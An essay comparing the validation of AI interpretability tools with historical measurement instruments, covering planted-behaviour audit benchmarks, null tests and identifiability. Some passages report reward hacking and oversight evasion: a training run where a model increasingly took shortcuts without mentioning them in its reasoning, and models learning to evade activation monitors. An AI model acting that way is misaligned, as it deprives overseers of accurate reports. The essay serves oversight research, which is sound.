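As with LIGO's secret injection, the answer key can be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, based on Qwen3-14B, before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only 7 passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little hidden behaviour to find.

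A planted behaviour can also be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models with planted behaviours to the same models before those behaviours were trained in. The differences in activations revealed the subject of the extra training. These traces were strong enough to obscure the effects of ordinary chat training, so a tool that detects them may miss an unwanted behaviour that a model learned during ordinary training.

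Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the method of planting matters. They used seven methods to train three harmless quirks into small models. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An activation oracle led to the right answer 41 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 11 per cent when the quirk had been mixed into the data of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. It was 16 per cent when a second model had learned the quirk only by imitating the replies of a model that already had it.

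*Narrow Finetuning* recommends adding plenty of unrelated training data to make planted behaviours more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues found that this did not reliably make them harder to detect. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, success fell in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four.

More realistic models are sometimes easier to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 of the same models with the logit lens, which translates activations at an inner layer into likely next words. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly the logit lens revealed its quirk (a rank correlation of 0.76). Among medical models with planted biases, those with a racial bias revealed it more if they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but those with a gender bias revealed it less if they had kept more of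 their ability to chat. These are only correlations, but they suggest that damaged test models can make a method look worse as well as better.

### Furman's dilemma

Zach Furman has described a dilemma for anyone who builds such tests. If researchers train a network naturally, they can't be sure which algorithm it learned. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, they know the answer, but the network may not resemble one trained naturally. Furman still thinks the tests are worthwhile, but he concludes that a rising score on them cannot replace the ordinary scientific work of looking for ways a result might be wrong.

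InterpBench has the second problem, as its small gradients show. AuditBench has both, because its training is artificial and its answer key lists behaviours rather than algorithms. If an SAE helps an investigator discover a model's secret loyalty to Russia, it has been useful, but nobody has checked whether the latent's label correctly describes how the model produces the behaviour.

The reply in InterpBench's defense is that the tests replace many doubts with one practical problem, making the test models realistic enough. Researchers can make gradual progress on it. InterpBench's networks are already more natural than Tracr's, and Gupta and colleagues propose putting many circuits into one network and assigning the steps of a program to directions within a component rather than to whole components.

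This is a good reason to keep building better test models, but it depends on people being able to tell when a model has become more realistic. So far they rely on proxies, such as the distribution of a network's weights or its score on a knowledge test. Wang and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for these proxies without making the models more realistic. Collins had a similar worry about artificial pulses in gravitational-wave detectors.

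Before anyone relies on planted answers as a guide to natural ones, a method's results should at least stay similar when researchers change how they plant the answer, but at present they do not. Szablewski and colleagues found that the training methods that made a quirk easiest to detect in one family of models often did not do so in another.

Better evidence would come from faults that nobody planted. Developers sometimes discover a problem in a model by ordinary means, such as complaints from users. They could then give that model and an earlier version without the problem to auditors who have not heard about it. The auditors' success rate could be compared with their rate on planted faults. This would provide the kind of overlap that makes it safer to extend a temperature scale. The sample would lean towards easy cases, though, because people had already noticed these faults without the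 method.

Auditors could also record what they infer about an ordinary model from a tool, use it to predict how the model will behave on new inputs, and then test the prediction. AuditBench may already contain guesses that could be tested this way. Llama had quirks of its own before the extra training, and an investigator that reports one of them instead of the planted behaviour gets no credit. Someone could check which of the guesses marked wrong are true.

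## What agreement between instruments proves

Most of the older instruments, including some that people later abandoned, passed at least one check. The table compares them. A dash means a check was unavailable or had little effect on the outcome, and bold marks what decided it, if anything did.

| Case | Fixed point | Comparability | Robustness | Intervention | Null test | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
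| Thermometers | Passed | **Air passed, mercury failed** | Passed after corrections | Passed | – | Inconclusive |
| Wedgwood's clay scale | Failed (metals in the wrong order) | Failed | **Failed** | Partly passed | – | – |
| Microscopes | – | Passed | **Passed** | Passed | – | Passed |
| Mesosomes | – | Passed | **Failed** | – | – | – |
| Speed of light, 1935–50 | – | Passed | Passed, then **failed** | – | – | – |
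| Atomic clocks | Passed | Passed | **Passed** | Passed | – | Passed in simulation |
| Weber's bars | – | **Failed** | **Failed** | – | Passed, then failed | Failed |
| LIGO | – | Passed | Passed | – | **Passed** | Passed |
| Psychological tests | – | Often passed | Mostly failed | Rarely tried | – | – |
| Polygraph | – | – | – | – | Partly passed | Partly passed |

Some of these entries are debatable. Franklin and Collins disagree about what ended the dispute over Weber's bars, and the failed null test was arguably the best evidence against Weber. Nanninga's work on mesosomes does not fit neatly under any heading, because he changed the preparation and not the cell. Historians studied these cases because they are striking, so the table cannot show how often an instrument that passes a given check turns out to be sound.

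### What the successes share

The successful instruments passed several checks with different weaknesses. Any peculiarity of air can affect two air thermometers in the same way, but Joule and Thomson could measure it by forcing air through a porous plug. Time-shifting LIGO's data does not account for a disturbance that strikes both detectors at once, but magnetometers and seismometers may detect it. The mesosome was seen far more often than LIGO's first signal, but chemical fixation could have produced nearly all of the sightings.

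Investigators in the successful cases could also usually find out why two readings disagreed. They traced disagreements to the glass of a thermometer, the height of a clock above sea level, or a wrong sign in LIGO's injection software. Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) explains that if two instruments measure the same thing, any difference between their readings must come from the instruments or from how they interact with it, so the difference is a clue to their faults. But Wimsatt adds that what people can learn this way is "in direct proportion to what we already know". Regnault knew enough about glass to suspect it, while psychologists often know too little to say where the fault lies when a test fails a prediction.

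Scientists did not always need a complete explanation. The Royal Society's committee recommended steam without agreeing on why it worked. It mattered more that corrections still worked in later measurements. Corrected gas thermometers became the standard for platinum ones, and later experiments agreed with the speed of light that Aslakson measured with radar. By contrast, the agencies that used the polygraph seldom learned which employees' results were wrong, so they had little evidence for correcting it.

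The successes differ in how much theory supported them. Thermodynamics eventually explained why gas thermometers work and how far each gas departs from the ideal. LIGO's physicists had a theory of their signal before they had a detector. Microscopists saw many things correctly before Abbe explained how their instrument forms an image. *Measurement under uncertainty* (Şerban, 2025) uses early research on the electrical activity of living tissue to question the common view that reliable measurement needs an elaborate theory. The microscope supports that doubt. But a theory lets people calculate corrections and predict where an instrument will fail. Without a theory, they have little reason to trust the instrument outside the range they have tested, as Wedgwood's scale showed.

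Psychologists largely lack such a theory, and their methods often don't agree. Wimsatt reports Campbell and Fiske's view that this is a major difference between the social and natural sciences. He adds that natural scientists have been lucky because they can often isolate the thing they study and ignore its surroundings.

### Chang's coherentism

Philosophers disagree about what this kind of success shows. It is hard to treat coherence as proof of truth, because several incompatible systems might each be coherent, and a community can converge on an error.

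In the passages NYU quotes, Chang presents coherentism as a philosophy of progress rather than justification, so he does not offer coherence as proof. Investigators accept an existing system, even if they suspect it is imperfect, and try to improve it. They make progress when they improve any quality people generally value in knowledge, such as consistency, simplicity or the ability to predict new phenomena. Chang argues that truth cannot serve as a criterion for judging progress, even though it may be the ultimate aim of science.

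Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress. Enrichment refines a system without contradicting it, as when people added numbers to the thermoscope. Self-correction uses a system's own results to change it. His example is his scratched glasses, which let him see well enough to notice the scratches.

Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the temperature of the mixing vessel affected the result. To avoid this, the vessel would have to start at the mixture's temperature, which is what he was trying to measure. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to that temperature and repeating. Suppose the fluids alone would settle at 60 degrees and the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at 50, the first result is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59.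 The next two are 59.9 and 59.99. The procedure removes the error due to the vessel but not any error in the thermometer. If the thermometer read two degrees too high, the results would converge just as smoothly on 62.

Chang accepts that there can be several coherent systems. In *Pragmatic Realism* (2016), he proposes counting something as real if a coherent activity relies on its existence and basic properties. Joseph Priestley's chemistry relied on phlogiston, a substance supposed to make things burn, and guided successful experiments such as turning mercury calx back into metal. Chang therefore counts phlogiston as real, although modern chemists have no use for it. In *Realism for Realistic People* (2022), he argues that systems of practice with no common measure can each contain true statements.

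This pluralism is easier to accept for some measurements than for others. Psychologists can keep one questionnaire for life satisfaction and another for mood, since people may want to know about both. But someone building a furnace needs one melting point for gold. Chang's principle of single value also implies that Wedgwood's figure and the modern one cannot both be right. Chang could reply that clay and gas thermometers measure different quantities, but that would commit him to Bridgman's position and its drawbacks.

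Shared error is a harder problem for Chang. Self-correction usually starts when two results conflict, and the sea captain and the watchmaker who set their clocks by each other never see a conflict. Dewulf (2026), in *Chang's Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, suggests that the community and history of a practice could limit what counts as coherent, but finds this in tension with Chang's defence of truth, reality and progress. Such a limit would not always help to find errors either. When Nanninga questioned the mesosome, the community and history of electron microscopy were mostly against him.

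### Isaac's fixed points

In *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, Isaac (2019) agrees with Chang about how measurement develops but draws a more realist conclusion. He argues that successful measurement reveals stable features of the world that do not depend on anyone's interests or theories. He calls these features fixed points, a broader use of the term than for the melting ice on a thermometer scale. According to his fixed-point realism, the distances between these points on a scale describe them completely. Even if a theory of what temperature is turns out to be wrong, the boiling point of water will keep its place relative to the freezing point of oxygen.

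Measurement succeeds, in his sense, when it is precise and when methods that rely on different theories converge. One of his examples is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin estimated it from the random jiggling of small grains in a liquid. Millikan measured the charge of the electron, e, with drops of oil, and divided it into the charge of a mole of electrons, F:

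N = F/e ≈ 96,485/(1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹) ≈ 6.02 × 10²³.

Perrin used random jiggling as evidence, while Millikan treated it as noise. Isaac points out that all the methods for measuring Avogadro's number assume that matter consists of particles, so he does not rest his case on their agreement about that. But none of them assumes the number's value, so he takes their agreement on it as evidence of something in the world. For the same reason, Skaer's two microscopes gave better evidence of where the dense bodies were than of what they were.

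The argument from precision depends on the distance between two numbers being fixed before anyone takes a reading. Biologists who find that guinea pigs differ from typical rodents can redefine the category to include or exclude them, but Regnault could not redefine the gap between 354 and 360.5. Repeated results will come closer together only if the thing being measured is stable enough. By 1911 Millikan had measured Avogadro's number to four significant figures, and by 2014 physicists had more than nine.

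Temperature scales raise a difficulty for this view. Thomson's 1848 scale and the modern one agree at 0 and 100 but not elsewhere. The step from 100 to 200 on the modern scale is as long as the step from 0 to 100, but on the 1848 scale the same step is about a fifth shorter. Both scales are coherent, and no experiment can show that one of them has the true distances. Readings can be converted between them, so using either one leads to the same predictions. After conversion, the points are still fixed and in the same order, but the relative distances between them change. Isaac can still say that the points are real, but the distances depend partly on the choice of scale.

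The second objection concerns the strength of Isaac's conclusion that convergence supports fixed-point realism directly, without an inference to the best explanation. In the 1930s and early 1940s, measurements of the speed of light converged with apparently high precision on a value about 16 km/s too low. To know whether such agreement comes from light or from investigators' expectations, one has to compare the two explanations. Isaac's realism is easier to defend if it claims less precision. The accepted value was wrong by less than 0.006 per cent, so physicists were right that light has a stable speed and nearly right about its value, but they underestimated their error.

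Fixed-point realism may not apply to psychological tests. Isaac counts a procedure as measurement only if the distances between its values are meaningful, and questionnaire scores may not meet that condition.

### Wimsatt and false independence

Wimsatt uses robustness as a criterion for what is real. People trust that a table is there because its edges are in the same place whether they look at or touch them. He thinks seventeenth-century philosophers relied on the same idea when they said shape belongs to objects themselves but colour does not, since people can see and feel a shape but can only see a colour.

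He supports this with probability. If an argument has m steps and each has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With ten steps and a 5 per cent chance of error at each, that is about 40 per cent. If m independent arguments lead to the same conclusion and each has a chance p of failing, the chance that all fail is p^m. For three of the ten-step arguments, this is 0.40³, or about 6 per cent. Several unreliable arguments can support a conclusion better than one fairly careful argument, provided that they fail independently.

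Wimsatt warns that methods that seem independent often are not. His main example is group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help whole groups survive or reproduce. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade reviewed 12 mathematical models, nearly all of which implied that group selection is rarely important. Yet in his own experiments with flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm selection between individuals. Wade found five unrealistic assumptions that many of the models shared. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. Each assumption made group selection look weaker. Some of the modellers had been sympathetic to group selection, so prejudice against it doesn't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals.

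He therefore takes the danger of a shared error seriously, but he admits that even the best investigators can miss false independence for a long time. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Seeing Things*, a review of a later book by Hudson, Hudson's objection to the argument for robustness also concerns the notion of independence.

Methods that rely on different materials or theories can still share an error. Such methods are commonly considered independent, and Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence. Hacking had it in mind when he described different microscopes as unrelated pieces of physics. But glutaraldehyde and osmium tetroxide are different chemicals, and each could produce false membranes in a methane-producing microbe. The clustered results for the speed of light also came from several different methods.

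Schupbach rejects the standard formal definitions of diverse evidence and proposes one based on explanation. On this account, a new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. Freezing cells could do this for the mesosome because it avoided the chemicals that might have produced it. Another chemical fixative might not have ruled that explanation out. The account also requires someone to think of the rival explanation first, and for years few microscopists suspected osmium. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, questions how far the account applies to agreement between models.

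Wimsatt's approach is more useful against rival coherent systems, at least when they describe the same thing. If they disagree, investigators must either find the fault in one of them or give up the assumption that they describe the same thing. Radar engineers and surveyors looked for the fault when their distances did not match. The captain and the watchmaker could do the same if a traveller arrived with a watch set in another town. For well-being, it may be right to give up the assumption, since nobody has shown that life satisfaction and mood are measures of a single quantity.

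### Uncertainty and circular reasoning

In *How uncertainty can save measurement from circularity and holism*, Ritson and Staley (2020) study a measurement that appears circular. Physicists on the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider measured how often colliding protons produce W and Z bosons, two kinds of short-lived particle. To calculate the rates, they needed simulations that include a description of how a proton's momentum is shared among the particles inside it. They then used the results to test several competing descriptions of this kind, so the test could in principle favor the description used in the simulations.

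Ritson and Staley explain how physicists avoid this in three stages:

1. They calculate a single value from one set of assumptions. It is useless for testing a theory, because nobody knows how far it might be wrong.
2. They add a statistical uncertainty for random variation in the data. The test is still circular if the calculation assumes the description that it supports.
3. They repeat the calculation with plausible alternatives to each assumption, and widen the stated uncertainty to cover the different results.

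If switching to another description hardly changes the result, the result cannot favour one description merely because it was assumed. A large change would make the uncertainty too great to favour any of them. In the ATLAS measurement, the choice of description added at most 0.1 per cent uncertainty to a correction factor whose total uncertainty was between 1 and 2 per cent. The ratio of positive to negative W bosons was 1.295, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.003 and a further uncertainty of 0.010, which was precise enough to distinguish between some of the descriptions. The ratio of W to Z bosons was 10.31, with uncertainties of 0.04 and 0.20, and could not distinguish between them. Joule and Thomson's correction to the air thermometer was similarly safe, because an error in their thermometers would barely have changed it.

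This method also partly answers Duhem's point about groups of hypotheses, because physicists can vary the assumptions separately and see which ones matter. De Luc could have repeated his calculation with different assumptions about the specific heat of water, which would have shown how little his mixtures proved.

The method handles rival systems only if someone includes them among the alternatives. All of ATLAS's alternatives belong to the same general theory of quarks and gluons, so the comparison doesn't test any system that rejects that theory. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga has objected that there is no general way to identify the background assumptions that might be wrong. Ritson and Staley concede that physicists can only manage this risk, because no procedure will find every possible error, but reply that physicists would never report anything if they waited for such a procedure.

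The historical record suggests that physicists have often estimated their uncertainty badly. In every set of measurements that Henrion and Fischhoff examined, large errors were more common than the stated uncertainties implied. If all investigators overlook the same source of error, none of their estimates will include it. But publishing these estimates also helped to expose the problem, because Birge needed them to tell that results for the speed of light agreed too well.

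Many measurements come without such estimates. Beauchemin and Staley (2026) argue in *Uncertainty* that investigating uncertainty is still crucial then, even if it doesn't produce a number. Nanninga's work on the mesosome is an example, since he traced the error to osmium without calculating a probability.

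## Where interpretability differs from the earlier instruments

Regnault could assume that a hot bath had one temperature, that water would boil the same way the following year, and that using thermometers would not change how heat behaves. Neural network researchers can't safely make the equivalent assumptions. But unlike Regnault, they can copy what they study, repeat an experiment on it exactly, and change any part of it.

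### Several answers to one question

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional content. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and each can pass a statistical test by luck, so with 10,000 volumes and a 5 per cent threshold, about 500 would pass. Correcting for the number of tests removes the effect.

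*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, an early Google language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. Correcting for multiple tests would address the correlations, but it would not help when a probe beats guessing by a wide margin and still does no better on a trained network than on a random one.

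The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail. The right-hand column of the table adds examples from older instruments.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Older example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Results vary with the sample, the random seed or the number of tests | Steam readings that differed by a quarter of a degree from day to day |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A straight-line formula for clay that shrinks unevenly |
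| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Different temperature scales that fit the same mercury and alcohol readings |
| Mismatched claim | The method measures something other than what the claim is about | A polygraph that records fear and an examiner who reports lying |

Ordinary statistics can reduce estimation error, and comparison with random networks exposes many mismatched claims. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem and identifies two sources. Underspecification means the data are insufficient to distinguish between explanations, as when many different probes fit the same activations. It mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes and SAEs, and the usual remedy is to allow only simpler explanations. Overdetermination means the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. It mainly affects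 methods that intervene, such as ablation, and the remedy is more targeted interventions.

Underspecification was a serious problem in thermometry, but overdetermination did not arise, because a bath does not have two temperatures that could each raise the mercury on their own.

### Two routes to the same output

An appendix to the paper shows overdetermination in a system with only two internal parts. The input X is 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either part alone would be enough to produce it.

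To find out which circuit produces the output, investigators usually keep the parts in a proposed circuit, set the others to 0, and check whether the output is still right. The table shows what each circuit predicts.

| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
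| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The usual test covers only the columns for X = 0 and X = 1, and three circuits pass it. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between "A only" and "B only", and because the two parts are interchangeable, no preference that treats them alike can break it. Choosing the smallest also rules out "A and B", the one circuit that matches the whole system in every column. Removing one part at a time fails too, because removing either one leaves the output unchanged, which suggests that neither matters.

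Forcing each part to 1 resolves the ambiguity. Further interventions can only narrow the set of explanations that fit all the results. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but in a large network, backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately and output 1 if either is true.

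Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on this network by swapping internal values between inputs, as in InterpBench. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the network. The team also started from circuits and found many that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had several valid interpretations.

A network with six hidden neurons is far smaller than a language model, but a larger network probably has more room for duplicate routes. The problem has also come up in ordinary research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention in *Evaluating Explanations* that Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) analysed the same algorithmic task and reached apparently valid explanations that contradict each other.

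But many questions about a network have a single answer. Forcing A to 1 has a definite effect on the output, so Chang's principle of single value holds for the effect of an intervention. The principle can fail for the further claim that a component with a large effect is where the mechanism is located.

Temperature scales also involve a choice, but converting readings from one to another leaves every prediction unchanged. "A only" and "B only" give different predictions for what happens when someone forces A to 1, so researchers can't choose between them by convention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the candidates until they find an experiment that separates them.

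### New models every few months

Regnault published his main results seventy years after the Royal Society's committee reported on boiling water, and the committee's findings still applied. AI developers release new models within months, so a model may be out of date before anyone has studied it properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

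A new model design can also remove what an interpretability tool relies on. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model work outside the sequential reasoning steps that most reasoning models use. If more of the work happens there, monitoring those steps will reveal less of it. The older instruments also changed, but usually because their makers wanted to measure better. LIGO's physicists, for example, upgraded their detectors while the black holes they studied stayed the same.

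Researchers do not need their old readings to carry over if the procedure does. Technicians calibrate each platinum thermometer at a few fixed points without repeating Regnault's experiments. Similarly, developers could run a standard set of null tests and planted answers on every new model. They still could not assume that a probe is as accurate on the new model as on the old one, just as doctors cannot assume that a test is equally accurate in two populations.

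Technicians can calibrate a platinum thermometer at a few fixed points because physicists know how platinum's resistance changes between them. Researchers have no comparable laws for neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi urge them to look for some, and compare listing a model's features to naming beetles without learning how they evolved. Researchers have a little to build on, such as evidence that networks reuse components called induction heads for many tasks. But attempts to show that different models share the same features and algorithms have had mixed results, so for now developers have to repeat most checks for each model.

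### When training changes the reading

A thermometer affects what it measures, since a cold bulb slightly cools the liquid around it. The effect is much the same each time, so people can calculate a correction. Training, by contrast, adjusts a network in many small steps that each tend to raise a score. If that score depends on an instrument's reading, training may improve the reading without fixing the fault the instrument was meant to detect.

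*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words about shortcuts in the reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and disclosed 89. If shortcuts rose in line with the signs, it took 126 at the end, of which it disclosed about 80 and left about 46 undisclosed. A count of only the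 disclosed shortcuts would have fallen by about 10 per cent, although the total had risen by 26 per cent.

In a comparable run where the reasoning could not affect the score, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the change, much as Nanninga's comparison pointed to osmium. Google could detect the change because it could also recognise shortcuts by examining the solutions. Judged by its written reasoning alone, the model would have seemed to be improving.

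Models have also learned to evade activation monitors when training rewarded them for it, although training might distort readings taken from activations less easily than it distorts written reasoning. The obvious precaution is to keep the instrument out of training, and Google says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

That precaution does not cover every use. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, 20 of which are deceptive, and discards any that a probe flags. If the probe catches 16 of the 20 and flags no honest versions, 84 remain, 4 of them deceptive. This usefully cuts the deceptive share from 20 per cent to about 5, but running the probe again would miss the same four. To find them, the developer would need a different instrument, preferably one not used in the selection.

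### Errors outside the tested range

Sanchez and Yu (2026) note in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that decision-makers often turn to interpretability when the stakes are high or the case is unusual. They also complain that researchers commonly test an interpretation method on a handful of very specific examples, whereas earlier machine-learning methods had to perform well on dozens of data sets or more.

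Even thorough ordinary testing reveals little about rare errors. If a method makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent tests, its true error rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, because a method with that error rate would have about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing them all. A company that applied it to a million conversations a day could then get 3,000 wrong readings daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Wedgwood measured temperature by the shrinkage of clay, which is gradual, and he still went wrong when he extended his scale far beyond the range he had checked. A model can change its behaviour abruptly, like the one that promoted a fictional cloud company only to business customers.

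Some researchers hope to replace sampling with proof. In the compact proofs approach, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, a researcher turns an explanation of a network into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible input would give the exact accuracy but take far too long for any large model. A good explanation lets the program treat many inputs together, which shortens the proof and keeps the guarantee close to the true accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is weak but still true. This would be an excellent way to deal with rare errors, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models. The approach also requires a precise definition of success, which is hard to give for honesty.

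The more practical option is to search for rare cases. LIGO's physicists could learn how often noise imitates a strong signal without waiting 608,000 years, because they could make new background data by shifting their records. Researchers can similarly write unusual inputs or force a network into states that it rarely enters. Sanchez and Yu recommend sampling heavily from high-risk groups and from cases close to the boundary between two decisions. Such searches find the kinds of errors that someone thought to look for, and researchers cannot use them to estimate how common those errors are without also knowing how often such cases arise.

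### What researchers can do that Regnault could not

Experiments on a neural network are easier to repeat and control than the early experiments with thermometers were. When a network gives an odd result, a researcher can usually restore the same weights and input, rerun the calculation and record every activation. The Royal Society's committee never found out why its steam readings differed from day to day. A researcher can also change one number in a network, leaving all the others alone, with a line of code, whereas De Luc spent four weeks shaking air out of a flask to change one condition of his experiment. Developers of commercial models have this access, but outsiders often don't.

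Null tests are also unusually cheap. Biologists cannot make a bacterium identical to the original except that it lacks one structure, whereas researchers can randomise a network's weights, or only those of one layer, or shuffle the labels on the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns such comparisons into a formal test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and calculates

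p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network)/(B + 1).

A small p means random networks rarely match the result. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies in each. Probes for sentiment in film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but never significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. The model's word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each word before any further computation, already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. When the embeddings were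 passed through random layers, the figure fell to about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random layers, so the model had learned to preserve or improve the geographical information.

These results do not show that BERT ignores sentiment. Like an SAE, a probe can succeed on a random network because different words still produce different activations. The test measures what the network adds to information already present in its input. This matters a lot to someone who claims that the network has learned a concept of sentiment, but not to a company that only wants to sort reviews.

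The null also has to suit the method. The paper suggests randomly rotating all the activations at one layer, which takes almost no compute. This is a sensible check for a method that interprets individual neurons, but it is useless for a linear probe. If R is the rotation, w the probe's weight vector and a an activation vector, then (Rw)·(Ra) = w·a. A probe trained on the rotated activations can therefore do exactly as well as the original, whatever the network has learned.

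### Five programmes for earning trust

Researchers disagree about how to use these advantages. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating interpretation as statistical inference. Researchers would first declare the questions that an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The score of an explanation e is then its average error,

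L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. If only one explanation has the lowest score, the task is identifiable. In the example with A and B, the task is not identifiable when the questions cover only ordinary inputs, but it becomes so when they include forcing each part to 1. Researchers would also report how large the lowest error is, how uncertain the result is, and which null tests the method passed. They could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but readers would be able to see that they had.

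Ayonrinde and Jaburi would judge explanations by virtues that philosophers of science have long valued, such as simplicity, successful new predictions and the ability to explain many things at once. Another of their virtues is being hard to vary. They measure an explanation E by

log P(data given E) − k(E),

where k(E) is its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small change would raise this number. Ancient astronomers could rescue their theory of the planets by adding another circle to an orbit, and SAE researchers can similarly add latents without a clear reason. Ayonrinde had earlier proposed scoring SAEs by the length of the description they give instead of by the number of active latents. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this gives a principled choice of dictionary size and a unique set of features.

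Google DeepMind's interpretability team judges methods by how much they help with concrete tasks. The case for this is strong where the outcome is easy to check, and comparisons on such tasks showed that SAEs often lose to simpler tools. But usefulness tests also need null tests. In one comparison, an SAE with random decoder directions matched a trained one at probing.

Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, and that interpretability should find it. Their main tool is causal abstraction, which defines what "implements" means. A researcher divides the network's internal parts into groups and assigns each group to one variable in a simple model of the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if changing a group always has the same effect as making the matching change to its variable. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network met this demanding standard for two algorithms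 at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, without rejecting realism, that anyone who wants to recover the true algorithm must first show that the evidence can single one out.

Sanchez and Yu's scheme, TRUST, has five tiers:

1. The AI system predicts well, and the interpretation describes it accurately and is relevant to its users.
2. Independent experts can check the interpretations, preferably without knowing which ones are controls.
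3. The interpretations are stable and mean the same thing to everyone who uses them.
4. The method works on many data sets, including some where researchers know the right answer.
5. The interpretations lead to new predictions that later experiments confirm.

They apply it to four methods:

| Method | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iRF, which finds combinations of factors in decision trees | Robust | Partial | Robust | Partial | Robust |
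| CD-T, which finds influential parts of a language model | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unaddressed |
| SPEX, which hides words to see how they interact | Partial | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial | Unaddressed |
| GCT, which finds what activates regions of the human brain | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Robust |

The best evidence for iRF comes from laboratory experiments, which confirmed four of five candidate genetic effects on heart muscle found with one version of it. Reviewers had also compared its candidates with random ones without knowing which were which. Four out of five is encouraging, but with so few tests it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent.

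The scheme itself needs an independent test. Yu helped develop all four methods, and the principles behind TRUST came from work on iRF, so iRF's top rating is not surprising. The table also gives little evidence about the tools that worry or encourage AI safety researchers, because it includes no SAE or deception probe. iRF is used to study collections of decision trees, and GCT is used to test hypotheses about brains.

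### Where the programmes disagree

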